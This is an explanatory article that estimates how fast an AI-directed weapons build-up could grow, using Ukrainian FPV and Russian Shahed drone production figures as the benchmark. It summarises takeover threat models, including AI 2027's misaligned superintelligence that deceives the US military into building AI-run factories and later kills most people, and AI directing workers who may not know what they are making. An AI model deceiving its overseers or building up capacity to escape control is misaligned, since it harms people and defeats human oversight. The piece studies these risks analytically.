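# Wartime drone production rates as a benchmark for AI-directed weapons manufacturing

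## What does wartime drone output have to do with AI?

Ukraine and Russia have been at full-scale war since February 2022, and both now build cheap lethal drones in numbers that few people expected when the fighting began. Such build-ups interest people who study the risks of AI because they can help estimate how soon a misaligned AI could have weapons in quantity if it directed or owned factories. A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its makers and users did not intend. No such AI has done this, so an estimate has to start from something people have done. The drone war is a good candidate because small makers with modest equipment reached mass production within a few years.

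One of the two main kinds of drone in the record is the FPV ("first-person view") drone, a small quadcopter that a pilot steers through its onboard camera. Most fly into their target, so armies use them up like ammunition. Production began in artisan workshops and passed two million a year, according to Denain and Rivière's *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI.

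A Shahed-type drone is a long-range, fixed-wing drone that flies into its target. The design is Iranian, and Russia calls the versions it builds Geran. Like a cruise missile, it can reach targets far behind the front, but it costs much less. A 2026 *Fortune* headline compared $20,000 drones with $1 million missiles. At those prices, a defender who fires one missile at each drone spends fifty times as much as the attacker.

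Wartime drones are a better comparison for an AI's weapons than tanks or missiles, mostly because of how they are made. Tanks and guided missiles come from a few specialised plants, and their output depends on how fast a country can enlarge those plants. Denain and Rivière put the fastest construction of a new factory at six to nine months in China and at two years or more in most Western countries. Drone makers largely avoided that wait because they could expand without purpose-built lines. An AI also could not use a conventional tank without a crew inside it, whereas a drone already takes its orders over a radio link or from software on board. A drone count is still not a measure of military power, because cheap drones cannot do everything an army does.

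### Counting drones

Figures for drone production mix several quantities. *Output* is the number of drones makers build, *deliveries* are the drones that reach the armed forces, and *capacity* is the number makers could build if they had the orders and parts. Capacity can far exceed output simply because nobody has placed the orders. An analyst at the British defence institute RUSI, quoted in RUSI's *Cost, speed and scale* (2026), said that even the big drone companies still had relatively small contracts, which was hampering their attempts to expand.

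The *annual multiplier* is one year's output divided by the previous year's. The *doubling time* is the number of months output takes to double at that pace, or 12 × ln 2 / ln m for an annual multiplier m. Suppose a maker builds 10,000 drones in one year and 30,000 in the next. Its annual multiplier is 3, and its doubling time is 12 × 0.693 / 1.099, or about 7.6 months. If the maker had the capacity to build 50,000 drones in the second year, dividing that capacity by the first year's output would give a multiplier of 5 and a doubling time of 5.2 months, which would overstate the growth in output.

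Real figures can conflict in the same way. The Noahpinion post *All non-drone militaries are obsolete* reported that Ukraine had gone from using a few thousand FPV drones a day to around 60,000 within a year. At that rate, Ukraine would use about 22 million drones a year, but Denain and Rivière estimate that the whole world built roughly 16 million drones of every kind in 2025. Output may have risen sharply since then, or 60,000 may be a peak. Either way, a daily rate of use is not a reliable guide to annual production without further checking.

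### From the record to an estimate

The inference from the war to an AI has three steps.

1. People built so many drones in so many months, under conditions that outsiders know fairly well: governments at war were buying, workers were willing, and makers could import parts.
2. An AI in charge of factories would have some advantages those people lacked, and would lack some advantages they had.
3. The wartime growth rate is therefore a starting point, and the analyst moves it up or down for each difference.

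Compared with a government at war, an AI directing weapons production would have advantages mostly in thinking. An AI that can do an engineer's work can do it at thousands of sites simultaneously, share what one site learns with all the others immediately, and redesign a product overnight. Its handicaps are mostly physical and legal. At the start, it cannot do physical work itself. It cannot tax, draft workers or requisition a car plant, and it has no army at the front reporting which designs work. If people come to see it as hostile, suppliers may refuse to sell to it and governments may seize its assets.

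Suppose the wartime record showed drone output doubling every eight months. An analyst who thought better planning would double the pace would estimate four months for AI-directed production, and one who thought losing a government's backing would halve the pace would estimate sixteen. The record supports only the eight-month starting figure. Each adjustment needs its own argument, and most of the disagreement is about the adjustments.

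Ukraine's wartime drone output is neither a minimum nor a maximum for what an AI could produce. Treating it as a minimum assumes that the AI would have everything Ukraine's drone makers had, including a state that wanted them to succeed. An AI that governments were trying to shut down might build nothing at all. The output would be a maximum only if whatever held back the wartime makers also held back an AI. That is plausible for some limits, such as the world's supply of a particular part, but much less plausible for a shortage of orders or the time people needed to work out good designs.

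Denain and Rivière make the most careful attempt at this kind of reasoning, though for robots in general and not for weapons. They collect cases of *demand shock*, a sudden, large and lasting rise in orders, and compare the annual multiplier before and after it. In the cases they think most comparable, the shock raised the multiplier by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. They are unsure whether such cases overstate or understate how fast robot production could grow. Demand for machines that could replace manual workers might far exceed demand in any of their cases, which would speed up growth, but a commercial boom would lack a wartime government's power to redirect whole industries by decree. They also assume ordinary human engineers, managers and workers, and don't consider what a superintelligent AI would change.

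The paper's drone row also shows how much the choice of starting rate matters. It gives world FPV output an annual multiplier of 1.11 before the war in Ukraine and 1.32 after, far below the 2.8 for American fighter planes in the Second World War. But 1.32 implies doubling about every 30 months, which is very close to the 33 months the paper reports for drones of all kinds. So the row probably tracks the world's drones in general, most of them outside the war. Ukrainian workshops that started from almost nothing grew much faster, and an analyst who used the wrong one of these two rates would be far off even before adjusting for AI.

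### Where the comparison comes from

The worry behind this question predates the drone build-up. In a 2022 post on the blog Cold Takes, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, argued that AI of merely human ability would be dangerous enough because there could be so much of it. Many earlier writers had instead imagined a superintelligence that invents irresistible weapons.

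Training a human-level AI would take far more computing power than running a copy of it. Using estimates by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky calculated that whoever trained the first one could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for a year. That is more than a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces, and equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, rent more computers, and find ways to run more copies on each one. Karnofsky thought that if they shared a goal hostile to people and coordinated, they would need places safe from shutdown (an "AI headquarters") where they could run servers and factories and build robots, drones and other military equipment.

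The argument is weakest in the step from population to equipment. Hundreds of millions of planners would still need to get drones built, and Karnofsky's essay gives no rate at which the headquarters could turn plans into hardware. The essay leaves open whether this would take months or decades, which matters because a slow build-up would give people time to notice and respond. A production record can help estimate how long it would take.

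*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) puts numbers on AI-directed manufacturing. It is a detailed story of one possible future, written by forecasters led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, and it has two endings. In the ending they thought more likely, a misaligned superintelligence called Agent-5 has become the US government's trusted adviser by mid-2028. It persuades the military that China is preparing terrifying new weapons, while China's AIs tell Beijing the same about the US. Both countries set up special economic zones, where the AI acts as central planner and officials waive most rules. Investors put in trillions of dollars, and people who have lost their jobs to AI come to work there for high pay. Agent-5 instructs them in every detail of factory construction through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses.

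The scenario is modeled on the Second World War, when car factories switched to making planes and tanks. Existing factories convert to making robots, the robots help build better factories, and so on. Some of the new capacity goes to consumer goods and some to weapons, but most goes to building more capacity. By the end of 2028 the zones produce a million new robots a month. On its own, the zone economy would double in about a year, and trade with the ordinary economy shortens that time. Denain and Rivière think that human managers could plausibly reach 5–10 million humanoid robots a year after three years of effort, if things go well.

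In AI 2027, the AI never has to fight for its factories because it has the permission, money and legal powers of two governments. Government support of this kind also made wartime conversion possible in the 1940s. Drones do not decide the outcome, since in 2030 the AI kills most people with biological weapons and uses drones against the survivors. Eli Lifland, a co-author, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, that the AI waits because it wants to be very sure it has built a base that can run without people. The speed of industrial growth therefore matters more in this scenario than the size of the arsenal.

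The authors have since moved their dates several times, both earlier and later. In November 2025 they added a note explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI and that their medians were somewhat later. The following month, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than their earlier model. By spring 2026, Kokotajlo's median for that milestone had moved up from late 2029 to mid-2028 (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expect an AI better than any human AI researcher to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They estimate that AI is already speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7, about five months ahead of the scenario.

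Other researchers expect slower progress. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027, while the researcher Ege Erdil gave 2040 as his median date for full automation.

All of these dates are for AI itself, and the authors have been much less definite about factories. Lifland told AXRP that robot doubling times are hard to predict, and that the team had no strong view on the exact number of years between superintelligence and takeover. Economists dispute the industrial forecast most sharply. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that AI's abilities are exploding but call growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10–15 years. For comparison, an economy that doubles every year grows by 100%. The figure of a million robots a month is therefore best read as conditional on superintelligence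 arriving on schedule, governments handing it the economy, and physical production responding as fast as the authors guess.

### Who plans and who does the work

"An AI that runs factories" can mean several things, and the wartime record fits some of them better than others.

The mildest case is *AI advising human managers*. People own the plant, make the decisions and do the work, while the AI drafts schedules, compares suppliers and looks for faults. This is close to how drone makers already operate, so wartime production rates apply with small corrections. People can also stop a misaligned AI most easily in this case, since a manager can ignore its advice.

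Under *AI-directed human labour*, people still do the physical work, but an AI plans it and instructs them. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which its publishers describe as a rough research note, imagines workers whose phones let an AI watch them work and advise them in real time. Forethought expects this stage to come early because it needs no better robots, and estimates a one-time gain of about tenfold in physical output. Luisa Rodriguez's summary of an interview with Kokotajlo describes the same arrangement, in which an AI coaches unskilled workers through construction by phone, and presents it as a possible stopgap until robots are ready. The drone record is probably most informative about this stage, because FPV production grew out of hand work in small workshops, and AI direction would change the planning but leave the manual work and the parts much the same. The AI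 would still need workers who show up and who either don't object to what they are making or don't know what it is.

In an *autonomous factory*, machines do all the physical work and AI does all the planning. Forethought stresses that many machines in many plants would make one another's parts and together reproduce the whole system, rather than any single robot copying itself. If they could do this without human labour, the result would be an *industrial explosion*, in which physical output grows very fast as machines build more machines. Forethought guesses that the number of robots might at first double in about a year. Wartime drone production provides almost no evidence about replacing human labour, because people have helped build every drone on record, but it can show which parts run short when output multiplies.

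People who follow robotics closely disagree about how soon the third case could arrive. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation in the magazine Asterisk, Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee discussed *self-sufficient AI*, meaning AI that could use the machines it controls to keep itself running and growing with no people left. Cotra thinks it is nearly imminent, while Lee thinks it may never happen. If Lee is right, an AI would always need human workers to make weapons, and the record of Ukrainian and Russian factories would remain direct evidence of how fast it could get them.

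## How did Ukraine reach millions of drones a year?

Ukraine had almost no drone industry when Russia invaded in February 2022. In ChinaTalk's podcast interview *How Ukraine Scaled to Millions of Drones* (2026), Cat Buchatskiy of the Snake Island Institute, a Ukrainian military research group, put production at that time at about 3,000 drones of every kind and said that 99% of them had come from China as complete systems. In July 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky put production at 10 million drones a year. Published figures for the period in between count different things, so the growth rate depends heavily on which ones an analyst compares.

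### What the figures count

The official output figures for 2022–2024 come from the since-dissolved Ministry of Strategic Industries and appear in Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukrainian companies produce 1.7 mln drones in 2024 against 1,200 in 2022* (2025). The ministry counted only models that the state had approved for military use, and it left out drones that charities, city councils and military units ordered for themselves. Those orders could be large. One drone regiment's commander said in 2025 that the state directly supplied about a third of drones, units bought another third with their own funds, and donors paid for the rest, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's defence forces report shortage of FPV drones* (2025), which drew on BBC reporting.

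Other counts are higher. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026* (2026) gives 800,000 drones for 2023 and 2.2 million for 2024. *Game of drones*, an October 2025 commentary from the Warsaw think tank OSW, also gives 2.2 million for 2024, as does the Georgetown Security Studies Review, which gives 600,000 for 2023.

Delivery figures are firmer because the defence ministry counts the drones it hands over. In December 2025 the defence minister, Denys Shmyhal, said the armed forces would receive 3 million FPV drones that year, almost 2.5 times as many as in 2024 (ArmyInform, *By the end of this year, the Armed Forces of Ukraine will*, 2025). That implies about 1.2 million in 2024.

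Capacity figures vary most. In March 2025 Glib Kanievskyi, head of procurement policy at Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, put capacity at about 4.5 million FPV drones a year and said the ministry planned to buy them all (*Glib Kanievskyi*, 2025). In June, Zelensky said Ukraine could make about 8 million unmanned systems of different types a year but lacked the money (Rozouvan, *Ukraine can manufacture eight million unmanned systems annually, says Zelensky*, 2025). At about the same time, a Kyiv Independent headline gave Umerov's figure as 4 million drones a year (*Ukrainian manufacturers able to produce 4 million drones per year, Umerov says*, 2025). By January 2026 the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine claimed capacity for more than 8 million FPV drones alone (*Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025*, 2026).

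Zelensky's target for 2024 was 1 million FPV drones (President of Ukraine, 2023), and deliveries exceeded it. He put 2026 production at 10 million drones and set a new target of 20 million with foreign support (Struck-Feshchenko, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*, 2026). In August he gave separate figures for long-range drones (Militarnyi, *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia*, 2026). Yehor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament, gave the latest estimate, 8–9 million FPV drones in 2026 (RBC-Ukraine, *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів*, 2026).

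| Year | Figure | Drones counted | Kind of figure | Who stated it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,200 | Approved models | Output | Ministry of Strategic Industries, in Interfax-Ukraine |
| 2023 | 415,030 | Approved models | Output | Ministry of Strategic Industries, in Interfax-Ukraine |
| 2023 | 800,000 | All military drones | Output | Euromaidan Press |
| 2024 | 1 million | FPV | Target | Zelensky, on the President of Ukraine website |
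| 2024 | About 1.2 million | FPV | Deliveries | Implied by Shmyhal's comparison, in ArmyInform |
| 2024 | 1.7 million | Approved models | Output | Ministry of Strategic Industries, in Interfax-Ukraine |
| 2024 | 2.2 million | All types | Output | OSW; Euromaidan Press |
| 2025 | 4.5 million | FPV | Capacity, and target for purchases | Kanievskyi, for Ukraine's Ministry of Defence |
| 2025 | 8 million | All unmanned systems | Capacity | Zelensky, in Rozouvan |
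| 2025 | 3 million | FPV | Deliveries | Shmyhal, in ArmyInform |
| 2025 | At least 4 million | All military drones | Output | Euromaidan Press |
| 2025 | Over 4.5 million | All types | Output (forecast) | OSW |
| 2026 | Over 8 million a year | FPV | Capacity | National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine |
| 2026 | 7 million | All military drones | Target | Deputy defence minister Serhiy Boev, in Euromaidan Press |
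| 2026 | 10 million a year | All types | Output (annual rate, July) | Zelensky, in Struck-Feshchenko |
| No date | 20 million a year | All types | Target | Zelensky, in Struck-Feshchenko |
| 2026 | About 300 a day | Long-range | Output or launches (August) | Zelensky, in Militarnyi |
| No date | 1,000 a day | Long-range | Target | Zelensky, in Militarnyi |
| 2026 | 8–9 million | FPV | Output (estimate, November) | Firsov, in RBC-Ukraine |

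At 300 a day, Ukraine would use about 110,000 long-range drones a year, roughly 1% of Zelensky's 10 million. Firsov's estimate works out to 22,000–25,000 FPV drones a day, less than half the Noahpinion post's figure of 60,000 a day used at the front.

Accounts of Ukraine's drone production often report capacity as output. The Australian Army Research Centre says more than 500 companies were producing 4.5 million FPV drones a year by 2025. That figure matches the capacity Kanievskyi hoped to buy, but deliveries reached two-thirds of it. The centre also calls the rise from 5,000 drones in 2022 a 900 per cent increase, though its figures imply a 900-fold increase.

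A similar error followed the defence ministry's statement of October 2026. Ukrinform's *Із початку року Міноборони законтрактувало на 300% більше БПЛА* (2026) quoted the ministry as saying that its procurement agency had already contracted 54% more FPV drones than in all of 2025, and that deliveries had grown to almost 3.7 times their earlier level. The headline of Powers (2026), *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*, reported this as a 370% rise in production, but a rise to 3.7 times is an increase of 270%. The ministry's figure also covers only deliveries through one agency, so it leaves out drones that units bought themselves or received from donors.

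The ministry did not specify which part of 2025 it was comparing with, but it was probably the same months rather than the whole year. The agency delivered 2.4 million FPV drones in all of 2025, and 3.7 times that would be 8.9 million. If the agency's 2025 contracts were close to its deliveries, contracts 54% higher would cover only about 3.7 million drones. The same months of 2025 were a low base for comparison because state supply fell short that spring.

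### How long did output take to double?

The simplest estimate of the doubling time compares 4.5 million drones for 2025 with Firsov's range of 8–9 million for 2026. At the midpoint of 8.5 million, the annual multiplier is 1.89 and the doubling time is about 13 months (12 × 0.693 / 0.636). The doubling time is 14.5 months at the low end of the range and 12 months at the high end.

However, OSW's 4.5 million is a forecast for drones of all types, and Kanievskyi's figure is a capacity. Firsov counted only flying FPV drones and explicitly left out bombers, fixed-wing drones and interceptors, so dividing his number by OSW's understates the growth.

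Comparing FPV drones alone, starting from the 3 million that the armed forces received in 2025, gives a multiplier of 2.7 to 3 and a doubling time of 7.6 to 8.5 months. This overstates growth, because Firsov was estimating everything Ukraine makes, while the 3 million may miss drones that came through donors or units' own purchases. Buchatskiy gave a figure of about 4 million FPV drones but did not specify the year. If that was the output in 2025, the doubling time is 10 to 12 months. The record for 2025–26 best supports a range of 8 to 12 months, and 13 months is a cautious figure. All of these figures depend on one soldier's estimate, which would require makers to run at about the full capacity the security council reported in January.

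Growth was much faster at the start. The state bought 500 FPV drones in 2022 and about 100,000 in 2023, according to the then digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, in Ukrinform's *More than 300 thousand UAVs contracted last year under 'Army of Drones'* (2024). Deliveries then rose about twelvefold in 2024 and 2.5-fold in 2025, which implies doubling times of 3.3 and 9 months. The early multipliers are large mainly because the starting numbers were so small. An analyst should use the later rates if they assume that an AI would begin with a working industry, but could justify something closer to the 2024 rate if they assume it would begin with a few workshops.

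### How the industry grew, and what held it back

In 2022 the main limit on production was a lack of orders. Buchatskiy recalled that anyone who wanted to fly a drone for Ukraine first had to convince the army that drones were worth exploring, and then probably had to take a Chinese consumer drone to the front themselves. UNITED24 (2023), the government's fundraising platform, reported that the state-backed Army of Drones programme had contracted 3,839 drones and delivered 2,124 by May 2023, after a year of work. Makers also had little experience of large-scale production. OSW found that the sector lost more than 2 billion hryvnias that year.

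Demand for drones grew in 2023 because Ukraine was short of artillery shells and soldiers had found that a cheap drone carrying explosives could do some of the same work. The government set aside 40 billion hryvnias (roughly $1 billion) for drones and rewrote the rules for making them. In Odessa Journal's *The results of the Army of Drones for the year 2023* (2024), Fedorov listed simpler certification, fewer permits and an allowed profit margin of 25% among the changes. The money and the new rules attracted people who had never made weapons, including, according to Buchatskiy, software engineers, people from video game companies and the former chief marketing officer of an automation firm, who now runs one of the biggest funds investing in defence start-ups.

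Simple designs made it easy for newcomers to start making drones, many of them in makeshift home workshops, and volunteers raised money to buy the drones. Using company registers, OSW counted 41 new firms in the aircraft industry in 2022, 132 in 2023, 183 in 2024 and 107 in the first four months of 2025. The category also includes conventional aircraft, but OSW attributes almost all of the recent growth to drones.

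Once there were buyers, output was limited by how long firms took to learn mass production. Buchatskiy said the biggest FPV makers took two to three years to get going, with no venture capital, only state contracts and their own money. One made almost nothing in 2022 and 2023, nearly went broke, and has since opened a factory in Germany. Small workshops still exist, but she calls the "garage shop" image of the industry a myth. The large makers now have hundreds of employees and run assembly lines in warehouses, many of them underground. One factory builds 10,000 drones a month. Building 8.5 million a year would take about 70 factories of that size, and the security council counts more than 160 companies making FPV drones.

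State orders grew with the factories. OSW reports government contracts for 1.6 million drones in 2024, worth 114 billion hryvnias. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s drone production soars, creating sky army ten times bigger* (2025) reports that monthly output rose from 20,000 to more than 200,000 drones over one year. That is a doubling time of 3.6 months, although the article does not specify which months it compares.

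By 2025 the factories could build far more than the state was ordering. The 3 million FPV drones delivered were two-thirds of Kanievskyi's capacity figure and less than 40% of the security council's. Zelensky blamed a lack of money. In April the procurement agency planned to contract for 2.3 million FPV drones that year, about half the ministry's stated aim, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine plans to buy 2.3 million drones for its military this year* (2025). Firms also complained that they had no long-term contracts, which made it risky to expand.

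Paperwork made matters worse. According to OSW, rules from December 2024 required suppliers to certify each model. The government wanted to bring order to drone forces that were operating more than 250 types, but the rules slowed purchasing and created openings for corruption. A battalion commander told the BBC that his unit now received 200–300 FPV drones a month, whereas a year earlier it had been able to launch up to 100 a day. OSW estimates that a brigade needs about 2,500 a month and actually uses several hundred. Through 2025, Ukraine therefore had idle production capacity while its units were short of drones.

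Money has been much less scarce in 2026. The procurement agency signed drone contracts worth 333.6 billion hryvnias in the first half of the year, twice as much as in the same months of 2025, according to the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Drone contracts totaling more than UAH 333 billion signed for the military* (2026). That is about $8 billion at the exchange rate OSW used in late 2025. Foreign partners paid for part of the expansion. In October, Powers reported that €15.4 billion of the EU defence support available to Ukraine by the end of the year was still unused.

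Two other limits, parts and pilots, have become more visible as orders have grown. Many parts come from China, and sharp price rises for key components threatened contracts for fibre-optic drones, which pilots steer through a thin cable that is immune to jamming. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year’s fiber-optic drone total to Front* (2026) reported that the ministry responded by introducing a way to adjust contract prices. LSE IDEAS (2026), a foreign policy think tank, cites an estimate that up to 80% of a mission's success depends on the pilot's skill, experience and adaptability. A factory can double its output in a year, but an army will gain much less from the extra drones if it cannot train pilots at the same pace.

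### Feedback from the front

Soldiers have influenced drone production more directly than they do the production of most weapons. Many units have their own workshops close to the fighting, where they take new drones apart and rebuild them for local conditions. Buchatskiy said makers cannot predict which radio frequencies a unit will need by the time a drone arrives, so soldiers almost always replace the radio equipment themselves. She thinks Western firms tend to fail in Ukraine because they have no engineers or assembly lines there to respond to such problems.

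Some units also choose their suppliers. Kyrylo Veres, who commands a drone regiment, said in LB.ua's *We have to invest our own funds* (2025) that makers have agreed to rework for free any product that is out of date when it arrives, and that he stops working with those who refuse. He also complained that 90% of manufacturers understand nothing about war.

In mid-2025 the defence ministry opened an online marketplace, DOT-Chain Defence, where brigades pick drones and the state pays. In its first two months, 12 brigades received 38,683 drones, on average 10 days after ordering. Delivery through the older central system could take one to six months. The marketplace was still small at the end of the year, when Shmyhal credited it with 200,000 of the 3 million FPV drones delivered. The ministry says in *95% of drones procured for the Defence Forces are Ukrainian-made* that the marketplace has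 made manufacturers compete harder and improve their products.

### Drones built and drones usable

A large share of the drones Ukraine builds are of little use when they reach a pilot. Serhii Sternenko, an activist who raises money for drones, estimated in September 2025 that up to 60% of FPV drones bought under state contracts were faulty or needed extensive rework, and said that more than half of the 2 million supplied were sitting in warehouses (The New Voice of Ukraine, *Most government-ordered FPV drones are unusable or need overhaul, Sternenko says*, 2025). Sternenko criticizes state purchasing, and his foundation repairs such drones. But the 3rd Assault Brigade, which checks every drone it receives, told LB.ua that it has to modify 50% of them.

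Bad manufacturing causes only some of that rework. Units reported poor batteries and cheap cameras that makers had fitted to win contracts on price. Much of the rest is routine adjustment, or fixes to things that worked when they left the factory but have since become obsolete.

Jamming is the main cause of obsolescence. Both sides transmit radio noise on the frequencies that the other side's drones use, which cuts off the pilot's video. TechRadar's *The second life of drones* reports that a frequency that stayed usable for six months in 2023 now lasts three months or less in some areas, and that the state buys drones in batches of 10,000 to 20,000. A drone that spends four months in the supply system can therefore be obsolete before anyone flies it. A battalion commander known as "Lyutyy" told LB.ua that his unit might fly a hundred drones out of 10,000 successfully before the enemy found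 a countermeasure, leaving the rest in the warehouse. Replacing the affected part costs about 4,000 hryvnias, against 20,000–25,000 for a new drone, so repair is usually worthwhile. But the repair workshops are small. Sternenko's handles up to 2,000 drones a month, or 24,000 a year, while the state delivers millions a year.

Many of the drones that fly miss or fail. OSW cites estimates that jamming stopped up to 75% of the drones the two sides used in 2024, and that 60–80% of FPV strikes do not destroy their target. It also reports that accuracy rose from 30% in 2022 to 70% in 2024. The strike and accuracy figures are compatible only if "accuracy" means something less than destroying the target, since a drone can hit an armoured vehicle without disabling it.

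Ukraine's strike records allow a rough check of OSW's failure estimate, which implies a hit rate of 20–40%. The Army of Drones programme counted 819,737 video-confirmed strikes in 2025, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Drone Army Hit 820,000 Russian Targets in 2025, Defense Minister Says* (2026). Dividing that by the 3 million FPV drones delivered gives about 27%, or one hit for every 3.7 drones, which is within OSW's range. The true rate for FPV drones is probably lower, because other kinds of drone made some of those hits and units also flew donated drones, though unfilmed hits would raise it.

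Long-range drones fare worse. Only about 10% reach their targets, according to RUSI research reported in Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*. At 300 a day, about 30 would arrive.

Fibre-optic drones avoid jamming entirely, but they cost more, carry less and manoeuvre less well. The military received 374,000 of them through agency contracts in 2025, about 12% of all FPV deliveries. An officer in Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026) similarly put their share of drones at the front at 15% at most. By April 2026 the agency had delivered more than 92% of the 2025 total in under four months, roughly triple the 2025 rate.

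The usable share affects the growth rate as well as the totals. Suppose output doubles in a year while the share of drones fit to fly falls from 50% to 40% because jamming changes faster. Usable output then rises by only 60%, and its doubling time is almost 18 months instead of 12. An AI that built up an arsenal before any fighting would have no pilots reporting from a front, so it might discover such failures only when it tried to use the drones.

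### How far outsiders can check the numbers

Almost every figure above comes either from a government at war, which has reasons to impress allies and unsettle Russia, or from soldiers and activists who want more or better drones. Most purchasing is secret. Of the 114 billion hryvnias in drone contracts that OSW counted for 2024, only 15.4 billion went through open tenders.

Financial statistics are the best independent evidence. OSW reports that the value of drones and other aircraft sold by Ukrainian industry rose from 14.1 billion hryvnias in 2022 to 23.6 billion in 2023 and 42.9 billion in 2024. If the industry had made only 1,200 drones in 2022, as the ministry counted, each would have cost almost 12 million hryvnias. Conventional aircraft must account for some of the money, but the ministry very likely missed many drones. The 1,400-fold growth that StateWatch, a Ukrainian research group,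 calculated from the ministry's count is therefore too high.

From 2023 to 2024, the value of sales grew 1.8-fold and company revenues about 2.3-fold. If unit sales had grown at those rates, they would have doubled in 10 to 14 months. Published unit counts grew faster, between 2.8-fold and 4.1-fold. Some of that difference is expected because cheap FPV drones took a larger share of production. The financial figures therefore support rapid growth, but they aren't enough to determine whether 2024 output was 1.7 or 2.2 million drones.

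According to customs records, Ukraine imported nearly 600,000 light drones from China in 2024, which would be about a fifth of all the drones it built or bought abroad that year. Yet Kanievskyi said that 96% of the ministry's drone spending went to Ukrainian manufacturers and suppliers, and some writers treat a share like this as the proportion of drones made in Ukraine. A Ukrainian supplier may resell imported drones, and volunteers import many outside state contracts. Official percentages are therefore more reliable as a record of who the ministry paid than of where the drones came from.

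Claims about long-range drones are the easiest to check, because both sides publish counts of attacks. In April 2026 the French analyst Clément Molin compared statements from the Russian defence ministry and the Ukrainian air force, and found that Ukraine was launching an average of 237 drones a day into Russia. Zelensky's August figure of 300 is plausible by comparison, but it is unclear whether he meant drones built or drones launched, and Russia has reasons to exaggerate how many it shoots down. No comparable count exists for FPV drones, which make up most of the total.

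## How did Russia mass-produce Shahed-type drones?

Russia builds most of its Shahed-type drones in the Alabuga special economic zone, near the town of Yelabuga in Tatarstan, more than 1,000 km from the Ukrainian border. The zone made no drones in 2022 and can now make several thousand a month. Ukraine's drones come from hundreds of firms, so Alabuga is the best evidence of how fast weapons output can grow when a government concentrates money, land and workers in a single complex. Alabuga also resembles the government-created special economic zones in *AI 2027*, where an AI plans the work.

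### From Iranian kits to Russian models

After invading Ukraine, Russia needed far more drones than it could build, so it turned to Iran. The first finished Shaheds arrived in August 2022. About three months later, a Russian delegation went to Iran to settle a $1.75 billion deal to produce the drones in Russia, according to *From Shahed to Geran*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies. The factory would be in the Alabuga zone, which Russia had founded in 2006 to attract Western companies. Those companies were now leaving.

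The plan moved production to Russia in stages. *A Closer Look at the Yelabuga UAV Factory* (Bermudez, Cha and Jun, 2026), a satellite study also for CSIS, gives the reported target as about 6,000 drones by August 2025. Iran would deliver 600 complete drones. Alabuga would build about 1,300 using its own airframes, then make both the airframes and the major components for the remaining 4,000 or so. According to Iran Watch's *Alabuga Drone Plant*, the zone reportedly sent employees and students to Iran in March 2023 to learn to make airframes. The earliest Alabuga drones contained Iranian components and differed from the imports mainly in a letter painted on the wingtip. By July 2023, Iran had delivered its 600 drones and Alabuga had assembled another 300.

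Russia saved time by taking over two unfinished halls from an earlier project, each 38,000 square metres, whose shells were largely complete by April 2022. Bermudez and colleagues infer from vehicle traffic and shipping crates that regular production had begun by September 2023, about ten months after the deal with Iran.

Later halls took much longer to bring into use than to build. Builders finished the shell of one in eight months, but the hall became operational only 20 months after work began. Two other sites took about 16 and 21 months. Denain and Rivière's figure of six to nine months for the fastest Chinese factories matches the time taken to build the shells of Alabuga's halls, but not the time taken to equip and staff them. These dates are estimates from satellite images, which cannot show activity indoors.

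By 2024 one of the original halls was probably making circuit boards and assembling electronic modules, according to the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, although many of the key chips still came from abroad. Russia also opened a second plant in 2023, run by the state-owned firm Kupol in Izhevsk. Defence Blog's *Russia ramps up kamikaze drone production with Chinese help*, citing documents seen by Reuters, reports that Kupol made 2,000 drones in 2024 and was contracted to make more than 6,000 in 2025.

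For about three years, engineers at both plants changed what the drone carried but kept its basic shape. The jet-powered Geran-3 still used the old airframe, which was too weak for fast manoeuvres. To get more speed, the engineers needed new airframes and new production lines for the Geran-4 and Geran-5. Both drones appeared publicly in January 2026.

### How many drones a month?

Russia does not publish production figures for its Shahed-type drones, so outsiders estimate them from leaked documents, intelligence claims and launch counts. Launches are a fair guide to output if Russia fires drones about as fast as it builds them, but the two can differ when Russia adds to or draws on its stockpile. An image caption in *Russia built five more halls for the drones it assembles* (Zoria, 2026) mentions a reserve of 6,000 drones, which is about a month's production.

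Launch totals also include decoys, which are cheaper drones used mostly to draw air-defence fire. *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026) gives a total of 54,538 launches for 2025, of which about 32,200 were armed, or roughly 2,700 armed drones and 1,900 decoys a month. Ukrainian officials began publishing the armed share only in September 2025, so the split for earlier months is Anokhin's estimate.

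The earlier figures come from leaked Alabuga documents. EurAsian Times' *Ukraine War* reports that Alabuga made 5,760 drones between January and September 2024 (640 a month), more than double its total for 2023. Its 2023 output was therefore under 2,880 drones, or fewer than 240 a month.

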